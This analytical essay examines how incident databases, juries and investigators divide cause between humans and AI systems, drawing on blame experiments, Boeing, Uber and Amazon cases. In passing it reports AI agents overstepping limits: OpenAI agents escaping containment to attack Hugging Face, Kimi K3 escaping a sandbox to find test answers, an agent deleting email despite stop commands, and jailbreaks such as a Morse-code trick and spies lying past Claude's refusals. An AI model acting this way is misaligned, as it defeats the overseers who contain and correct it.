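- On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) blamed a malfunction during testing.
- On 25 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) blamed "malfunction and unauthorized use".
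- On 6 September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which combined the attack with another event, blamed "malfunction and misuse".

The first explanation was reasonable, because at that point a criminal might have been directing the agent. The later ones are harder to interpret because they leave out who misused what. A coder working from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* would probably choose "human", because the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decisions about testing.

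### What the counts leave out

At least eight entries in the OECD monitor describe the Hugging Face attack, some of them together with other incidents. The AI Incident Database has one entry, *Incident 1604*, which includes twelve reports. Someone who counted entries could therefore find eight machine failures in the first database and one in the second.

Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search the country's local news for earlier cases, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Nearly all the Kosovo incidents involve fake or manipulated images and videos that a coder would probably attribute to people. The Kosovo incidents outnumber the whole group for AI agents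 and cybersecurity, which has 11. One editor's decision to look closely at a small country could raise the share of incidents attributed to people for the quarter.

These totals don't measure how dangerous a type of system is, because the databases do not record how often people use it. If reported agent failures rose from 10 to 30 a year while the number of tasks rose from one million to ten million, reported failures would triple, but their rate would fall from 10 per million tasks to 3. Comparing misuse with malfunction also requires usage figures for both.

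Incidents inside companies are the largest gap in the public record. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fear of lawsuits makes the companies that know most about AI failures reluctant to document them, according to a commentary on the AI Incident Database's site.

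Mandatory reporting will only partly fill the gap. California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised and aggregated information each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Outside researchers will not be able to check how anyone classified the causes of incidents unless those summaries describe the causes in some detail.

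### Recoding eight mixed cases

The small exercise below shows how much the entity field depends on the coder's rule. Six of the cases come from Atherton's list. The others are the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic test in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*. The entries are based on short public descriptions, so an investigator with the logs might change some of them.

| Incident | What a person did | What the AI system did |
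|---|---|---|
| 1471 | Followed an AI agent's advice at Meta | Gave advice that exposed sensitive data |
| 1542 | Gave an agent access to her email | Tried to delete messages despite commands to stop |
| 1556 | Sent a trading bot a trick instruction in Morse code | Transferred $200,000 in tokens |
| 1561 | Sent an unmanned US Navy vessel a command by mistake | Capsized a support boat |
| 1578 | Presumably set up a ransomware operation | Drove an attack on a company's database |
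| 1586 | Broke into an AWS customer's systems for extortion | Assisted with the work |
| 1604 | Ran hacking tests in a flawed enclosure at OpenAI | Got out and attacked Hugging Face |
| 1627 | Chose a fictional target whose domain matched a real company's | Attacked the real company |

A coder who chooses "human" whenever a person's decision was necessary would label all eight cases "human". A coder who chooses "AI" whenever the system made a necessary choice of its own would probably label six "AI". The exceptions are the Navy vessel, which may have only followed the mistaken command, and the AWS extortion, in which the AI may have been only a tool. A third coder might choose "human" if a person meant harm or gave the command that caused it, and "AI" otherwise.

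| Coding rule | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the human cause | 8 | 0 |
| Look for human intent or a direct command | 4 | 4 |
| Prefer the AI cause | 2 | 6 |

The human share is 100, 50 or 25 percent depending on the coder, although all three coders agree on every fact. I chose these cases because they are mixed, so the differences would be smaller across the whole database.

The way coders sort mixed cases could reverse the overall result. Of the 988 incidents in the AIID's count, 699 are coded with AI as the main cause and 281 with a human. If 210 of the 699, about three in ten, also needed a human decision, a coder who prefers the human cause would recode them as human, giving 491 human incidents and 489 AI incidents.

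### Fields that would record both contributions

The simplest fix is to replace the entity field with two fields, one for whether a human decision was necessary and one for whether an AI system's choice was necessary. Each would allow "yes", "no" and "unknown", so coders wouldn't have to choose between the human and the AI system. A human decision was necessary in all eight cases above, and an AI system's choice was also necessary in six.

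Aviation investigators already record several layers of cause for one accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, whose four levels run from an organisation's influence and poor supervision to the conditions in which people worked and their unsafe acts. A database for AI agents could combine those levels with the record of goals, means and execution that an investigator makes when setting out the causal chain. For the blackout, the entry might look like this:

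| Field | Entry for the blackout |
|---|---|
| Necessary human decisions | Engineer switched off the approval prompt; company allowed deletion |
| Necessary AI choices | Agent chose to delete and rebuild the control environment |
| Who intended the harm | Nobody |
| Autonomy at each stage | Engineer set the goal; agent chose and carried out the means |
| Organisational conditions | No tested backup beyond the agent's reach |
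| Evidence | Agent's log and company interviews, with the date of the last revision |
| Other entries on the same event | Their numbers, to prevent double counting |
| Amount of use | Number of comparable tasks that agents performed that year, if known |

*June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) added diagrams showing several possible causes for each incident, and notes on ambiguities and alternative interpretations. The published totals still rely on a single entity for each incident. MIT's researchers have suggested that models could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one, and the entity field would be a good place to try this first.

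Coding more fields would take longer and might reduce agreement between coders. Reporters seldom identify who approved what, so coders would mark many entries "unknown" at first. An "unknown" entry is more useful than a confident guess because investigators can see which facts to request.

The states are in a better position to ask who made which decision. The forms required under California and New York law cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model, but not who decided what. New York could improve its form without another statute because the amended RAISE Act lets the new oversight office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. The office could require the fields on necessary human decisions and necessary AI choices before the first reports arrive in 2027.

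## How people assign cause by intuition

A coding rule can settle how a database records a mixed case, but jurors, voters and officials mostly rely on intuition. They have to choose among several real causes without a formula, as the jury in *Benavides* did when it arrived at 67 percent. Judges use intuition too, and Carro and Lagnado, citing the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, note that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. An investigator therefore needs to know whether common-sense judgments depend only on what people and machines did or also on how someone tells the story.

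Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story about thefts from a fictional bank, then rated every party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the thefts would have been without each party.

### Who chose the method

In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts.

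| Average rating | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| Blame | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| Foreseeability | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Likelihood of the thefts without this party | 16.1 | 38.3 |

The last row is odd, because in the story Brown's request triggered the thefts. Participants may have assumed that another user would soon have asked for something similar. If so, they were answering about that kind of theft in general rather than about these particular thefts.

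The second experiment, with about 160 people, compared low, medium and high AI autonomy. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated his causality at 82.0 and the AI's at 62.2. When he asked only for money, the ratings were 50.9 for him and 79.5 for the AI. When the AI chose the goal as well, the ratings barely changed, at 48.0 for Brown and 78.1 for the AI.

Brown's rating thus differed by about 31 points depending on whether he chose the method, but hardly at all depending on whether he chose the goal. In the high-autonomy story, Brown told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign but didn't ask it for anything. Participants blamed him about as much as when he had asked for money (49.4 against 49.7). An investigator can't ignore who chose the goal, because a system that picks a bad way to do its job needs a different remedy from one that pursues its own goals.

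People who want to avoid blame could exploit the large drop in Brown's rating by keeping their instructions vague. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people delegated a task to an AI system and could profit by cheating. They cheated more when they gave the system only a goal than when they gave it explicit rules. If juries are lenient towards people who give vague instructions, they may encourage instructions that make cheating easier.

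### Swapping the roles

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles. The AI either ordered Brown to hack the bank or told him to make money, in which case hacking was his own choice. The table compares the causality ratings with those from the second experiment.

| Part in the thefts | Human in this part | AI in this part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 | 26 |
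| Carried out the order | 84.4 | 62.2 | 22 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 | 24 |
| Chose to hack | 92.7 | 79.5 | 13 |

Participants gave the human a higher rating in every part. Carro and Lagnado think this is most likely because people see AI as less autonomous. Participants may have doubted that a machine could refuse a criminal order, as a person can.

The gap may have a cause other than prejudice against humans. The swap changes both parties at once, so the first row compares a human who orders a machine with a machine that orders a human. An order to a machine may be much more likely to lead to a theft, and that would be a good reason to rate the person who gives it as more causal. A cleaner experiment would replace one party at a time, for example by having Brown give the same order to a human hacker.

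### One more firm, or one more component

The last two experiments, with about 160 people each, added parties to the story. In the fourth, the developer had either found before release that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and sold it anyway, or failed to test it properly. In the fifth, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the thefts and a separate tool that carried them out. These are the causality ratings when Brown asked only for money:

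| Version of the story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42.2 | 80.4 |
| Second experiment, which mentions his political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| With a negligent developer (rated 81.8) | 38.1 | 73.3 |
| With the AI split in two | 25.0 | 68.7 for the model, 78.4 for the tool |

Carro and Lagnado compare the last two rows with the second experiment. In that comparison, adding the developer lowered Brown's rating by 13 points without significantly changing the AI's, and splitting the AI halved Brown's rating. But the later stories left out the political campaign, so the first experiment is a closer match. Brown's rating was only 4 points lower than in the first experiment when the developer was added, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 17 points lower when the AI was split, which is unlikely to be chance.

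In the story with the developer, Brown also went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. If this detail had any effect, it should have raised his rating, so adding the developer may have lowered it by more than 4 points. When Brown ordered the hacking, neither change reliably reduced his ratings for causality or blame.

The result for the split AI is more troubling for an investigator because dividing the AI into a planner and a tool adds no new wrongdoing. A negligent developer is at least a new cause, though its negligence does not change what Brown did. Participants also rated each party on a separate scale, so rating the others did not require them to lower Brown's score.

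An official account of the blackout could have the same effect even if everything in it were true. If it described the agent as a planning model, an execution tool and a memory system, readers might see the engineer as a smaller cause than if it said "the agent". A developer's lawyer might try the reverse by listing the engineer's decisions one by one, though Carro and Lagnado did not test whether that works.

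### Vehicles, hospitals and robots

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame humans or machines more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both made mistakes. Carro and Lagnado cite two other vehicle studies in which people blamed the automated system more. They also cite a health care study in which people judged humans and machines similarly, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

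Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who did something wrong in each story. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one broke a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming one also reduced blame of the other. This fits Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, in which only the AI broke the law.

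It does not explain why people blamed Brown more than the AI when he ordered the hacking, since both then broke the law. Autonomy may explain the difference, because the AI was following orders, while the machines in Meier and colleagues' stories were not.

Autonomy also seems to matter when nobody can tell who made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people, using stories about a two-member team that processes bank loans. When the team discriminated against applicants or made some other error, participants held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This happened even when participants imagined being that human. Their belief that AI has less autonomy accounted for the effect, although the researchers had not registered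 their predictions in advance.

The way people are asked to assign blame can also change how much each party receives. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports on experiments by Joo, who sometimes gave an AI a name, age, height and hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Juries that assign percentages of fault have to divide blame, while Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately.

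None of Carro and Lagnado's stories involved a death. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people, more harmful outcomes increased blame of an AI system's designers and users but had little or no effect on blame of the system. Carro and Lagnado's ratings from a story about stolen money may therefore understate how harshly people would judge the humans after a catastrophe.

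### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how human operators can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that later clogged. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error".

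Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes, where they mainly monitored the systems. News reports emphasised the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of a story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

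The operator does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they could see that something was wrong.

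The blackout fits that description, so the first news reports would probably focus on the engineer who switched off the prompt. He resembles Elish's operators more than he resembles Brown, who asked for money and did nothing obviously wrong. This difference between Brown and the operators may be why Elish's cases and Carro and Lagnado's first experiment suggest opposite conclusions. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often operators take the blame.

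### Where the machine's share goes in court

A court cannot assign legal fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame the machine must assign its share to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who receives that share. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

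Three participants began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but moved the AI's 15 percent differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant who gave it all to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant who scaled up everyone's share | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant who moved it to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

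The third participant cut the deployer's share by 10 points, although nobody had said anything new about the deployer.

In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault. That figure includes people who raised every share in proportion, which is also how American courts usually divide the share of someone who can't pay. The better measure of distortion is the 27 percent of answers in which the victim's or user's share rose by more than this scaling could explain. A jury's percentages may therefore not show how much its members blamed the machine, and some of that blame may reduce the victim's compensation.

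Nguyen and colleagues also taught participants rules under which a small change in fault could decide who paid. Few participants took advantage of this, moving fault across the threshold in their rule in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned such a rule. One who did lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to recover damages, and called it "a small adjustment".

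### From blame to policy

Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants which safety measures they wanted, and a short search found no experiment that changed whom people blamed for an AI incident and then measured their support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from road safety. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues varied how a news story described a crash. According to BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions* (2023), focusing the story on the driver reduced blame of the victim by 30 percent. Connecting the crash to others like it increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds.

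Describing an event differently can change which policies people prefer. But in BikePGH's summary, one edit changed blame and another changed policy preferences, so a change in policy preferences need not depend on a change in blame. If an inquiry into an outage wants public support for better backups, it might do more by describing similar outages than by arguing over who caused this one.

Leib and colleagues give another reason not to infer too much from ratings of responsibility. In their study, people could give up some of their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. Participants considered those who had followed selfish advice more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a human, but they punished both groups about equally.

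Calling an event human error may not protect the company. *Psychology of Blame*, a blog post by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes experiments about a train collision and a university's internet outage. Participants held the organisation more responsible when they believed the cause was human error rather than a technical fault, perhaps because an error seems easier to avoid. If people judge AI incidents the same way, Amazon's insistence on "user error, not AI" could have made them blame Amazon more.

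Surveys show what the public wants but not whether blame is the reason. After AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, YouGov found that 56 percent of Britons held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible, while 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers. It also found that 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61 percent wanted stricter regulation of testing. The published summary does not show whether the people who blamed companies were the ones who wanted these measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey of 1,099 Americans to examine support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, but it tested trust and perceived risk as predictors, not blame for an incident.

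### Checks an investigator can use

These experiments suggest several ways for an investigator to test a judgment about the main cause. For the blackout, the investigator could do the following:

1. **Swap one party at a time.** Replace the agent with a human contractor who had the same instructions and permissions, then restore the agent and replace the engineer with scheduling software that switched off the prompt.
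2. **Rewrite the account at another level of detail.** Describe the agent once as a single system and once as a planner and a tool, and do the same for the electricity company and its departments.
3. **Add and remove the developer.** See whether the judgment of the engineer changes although his conduct does not.
4. **Change the question.** Ask readers to rate each party separately, and then to divide 100 points among them.
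5. **Remove the machine from the list.** If its share goes to the engineer, ask what he did to deserve it.
6. **Hide the outcome.** Ask someone who does not know about the blackout how risky it was to switch off the prompt.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. A harmful outcome made people think the harm had been more probable all along, and they then judged the person who had taken the risk as more negligent and culpable.

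A judgment that changes under one of these checks may still be correct. For example, a human contractor could have refused to delete the control environment and might have known that the hospitals depended on it. The investigator should look for evidence of such a reason in the causal record. There is no such reason if readers blame the engineer less only because the report now describes the agent as two components.

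The reasons are more useful than the scores, because people's ratings differ widely. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the standard deviation was often about 30 points. If five colleagues read one version of the blackout and five read another, their average ratings could easily differ by 20 points by chance. Nobody appears to have tested whether these checks improve real investigations. A jury that hears weeks of evidence and then deliberates may also behave differently from people who read a few paragraphs online. But the checks take an investigator perhaps an afternoon, and when a judgment fails them without a good reason, the report can list the human decisions and AI choices that were necessary for the outcome without naming a main cause.

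## What the human label prescribes and what it leaves out

When investigators conclude that people mainly caused a disaster, policymakers choose measures that act on people, depending on whether anyone meant harm. If investigators find misuse, policymakers try to keep bad users away from the AI system, stop it from helping them, and punish those who succeed anyway. If investigators find operator error, policymakers turn to training or disciplining staff.

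| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are, so a developer can ban a person and not just an account | Criminals use stolen identities or front companies |
| Tiered access | Everyone gets a limited model, and vetted users get more dangerous abilities | Vetted users can leak or lose their access |
| Refusal training | The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests | Users lie about their purpose or split the task into harmless-looking pieces |
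| Removal of dangerous training data | The developer leaves out material that teaches a harmful skill | The model may work out the skill from general knowledge |
| Account monitoring and bans | Software looks for suspicious use, and staff close accounts | Harm may come before the ban |
| Operator training | Staff practise supervising the system and spotting its mistakes | Tired or hurried people still make errors |
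| Criminal penalties | Offenders risk fines or prison | They do not deter people who expect to escape or who foresee no harm |

The 2025 espionage campaign tested several of these measures. The spies got past Claude's refusal training by lying about their purpose, and Anthropic's monitoring then caught them. Identity checks might have slowed their return after each ban, although a state agency can easily set up a convincing company.

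Identity checks, tiered access and monitoring all require the developer to run the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Some models rarely refuse in the first place. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model helped the testers develop exploits, which are ways of using software flaws to break into systems, and carry out offensive operations "without pushback", as The Decoder puts it.

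### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried removing data for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company took cyberattack-related material out of the model's training before releasing the weights. Moonshot then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

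| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The score rose by 47.7 points instead of 57.2. One likely reason is that finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was excellent at coding. The cuts may also have come too late to remove whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top.

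How much the cuts would hinder a criminal depends on the attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's chance of exploiting each flaw equals its test score and that the attempts are independent. A criminal who needs to exploit only one of three flaws would succeed 99.9 percent of the time with the uncut model and 99.3 percent with the released one. One who has to exploit five flaws in a row would succeed 61 percent of the time with the uncut model and 35 percent with the released one. Data removal therefore does more to protect a target with several layers of defence.

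The criminal could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the one Moonshot released. Moonshot's restraint would prevent more attacks if its competitors copied it, but older models would still be available because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators who blame operators may find a real error and still leave a dangerous design in use. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, which had larger engines set further forward than those of earlier 737s. They could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it down.

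MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Flight 610 that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. They did not know the software existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

Boeing had assumed that an MCAS fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, a failure that 737 pilots learn to stop with two cut-off switches. It expected them to respond within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the software inconspicuous, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

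After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on pilots to manage the danger. On 6 November Boeing issued a bulletin reminding them of the switches, without naming MCAS, and the FAA made the procedure mandatory the next day. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later. When Indonesian investigators published their first findings at the end of November, Boeing stressed that another crew had faced the same fault on the same plane a day earlier and had used the switches. That crew had help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

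Boeing started work on a software fix, but the planes kept flying. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still accepted the pilot procedure as protection until the fix was ready.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 went down six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The crew knew about MCAS and used the cut-off switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the United States followed on 13 March.

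Some people still blamed the pilots. In May 2019 Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. The remedy the FAA approved in November 2020 changed the aircraft as well as pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots also have to train in a simulator.

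Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the crew's handling of the emergency, poor maintenance and the design of MCAS. Blaming pilots contributed to the delay, but so did the time needed to write and test safety-critical software. Blaming pilots also made it seem safe enough to keep flying in the meantime, and an earlier grounding would have saved the people on Flight 302.

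### From bad drivers to safer cars

American road safety went through a slower version of the same change. Until the 1960s, officials and carmakers concentrated on teaching and policing drivers. Engineers and doctors pointed out that many people died in a "second collision", when their bodies struck the inside of the car. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) brought the argument to the public, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set vehicle safety standards. Carmakers had to fit seat belts and collapsible steering columns, which protect people no matter who caused the crash.

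The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. But only about 14 percent of Americans wore them in the early 1980s, and use rose to 86 percent by 2012 after states began fining people for not wearing them. The vehicle technology that saved the most lives thus depended partly on penalties for individuals.

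The older view survives in the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators chose one "critical reason" for each crash, the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases. NHTSA warned in its summary that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of the crash. Officials and self-driving car companies still cited the figure as the share of crashes caused by drivers, and in January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), asked them to stop.

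The survey has the same flaw as an incident database with a single field for the main cause. If a driver misses a stop sign hidden by an overgrown tree, the investigator records driver error, but the town can prevent the next crash by cutting back the tree. The figure may still be a fair estimate of how often a driver made the last mistake, but it doesn't limit how many crashes better roads and cars could prevent.

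### The driver of Uber's test car

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

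The NTSB also named her distraction as the probable cause, but found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators had contributed. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

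Uber treated the crash as a system failure. It put a second person back in the car, monitored operators in real time, and kept the vehicle's built-in emergency braking on during tests. The prosecution made none of these changes, and Vasquez's conviction fits the pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Still, Vasquez ignored a task she was paid to do, and a company can hardly run a safe test if its operators expect no consequences for watching television.

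### Default permissions at Amazon

The Kiro outage of December 2025 lasted 13 hours, according to Financial Times sources cited by GeekWire. It affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. Amazon argues that the same permissions problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the error, but points out that an AI agent made it.

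Amazon labeled the incident "user error" but adopted several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Decoder reports that the AI tools previously had the same permissions as a human operator, with no such review. The new rule would restrain a careless engineer as well as an agent, so it is a better remedy than retraining the engineer, which Amazon might have settled for if it had acted only on the label. But Amazon's statement mentions no change to how Kiro decides whether to delete something, and a reviewer who approves access may not know what the agent will do with it.

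Amazon also defended Kiro's default settings. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, and that the employee had broader permissions than expected. That defence does not address the default of letting an agent work with its user's permissions, which can include powers the user has never needed and may have forgotten about. In December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS previewed separate identities and rule checks for agents. Whether or not the outage prompted this, a separate identity would let a company give an engineer the power to delete a system without giving it to the engineer's agent.

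A second dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one incident involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI, an engineer followed wrong guidance from an agent that had used an outdated internal wiki, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*.

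Calling this human error would lead Amazon to teach engineers to check an agent's advice. Engineers should check it, but busy engineers use agents partly to avoid looking everything up. Correcting the wiki, or making the agent show the age of its sources, would protect engineers who don't check. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that listed new uses of AI among the contributing factors and said safeguards for them were "not yet fully established". Amazon denied to Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers would need the senior approval described in the headline.

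### When there is no outside user

Most safeguards against misuse are designed for customers whom the developer can identify, refuse or ban. During a test, the people giving instructions are employees or trusted evaluators, who may have turned off refusals to measure what the model can do.

In August 2026, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) recorded such a case. During a cybersecurity test in Britain, Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to escape its sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Constantin writes that it was looking online for the test answers. The escape did no direct harm. Identity checks, bans and criminal penalties would not have prevented it, because nobody involved was trying to misuse the model.

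An inquiry could still blame the escape on whoever configured the sandbox. The testers would then close the flaw, which they need to do, but this would not help them find out why the model looked for a way to cheat. A model with the same tendency might find a different flaw in the next sandbox. Moonshot's data removal could help a little, even if the developer had only criminal users in mind, because a model that is worse at hacking is also worse at breaking out.

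### Chatbot users who broke the terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied in November that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to his "improper use" of the chatbot. In its filing, quoted by PC Gamer, it noted that its terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

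The threat of losing an account can deter a fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager, whom a ban on self-harm should protect. The ban gives OpenAI a legal argument, but preventing the harm requires another measure, such as monitoring, which could have filled that role. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content in one such teenager's conversations, yet the conversations continued.

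The chatbot itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. The count alone does not prove that its replies were harmful, because advice to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. But the suit alleges that the chatbot answered questions about methods, and a finding of misuse would give OpenAI no reason to change such answers. OpenAI still added parental controls in September 2025, and it says it is continuing to strengthen ChatGPT's safeguards.

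The misuse argument is stronger when a user sets out to hurt other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Punishing a murderer makes sense whatever a chatbot told him, but a court may still have to decide whether the developer should have guarded against the crime.

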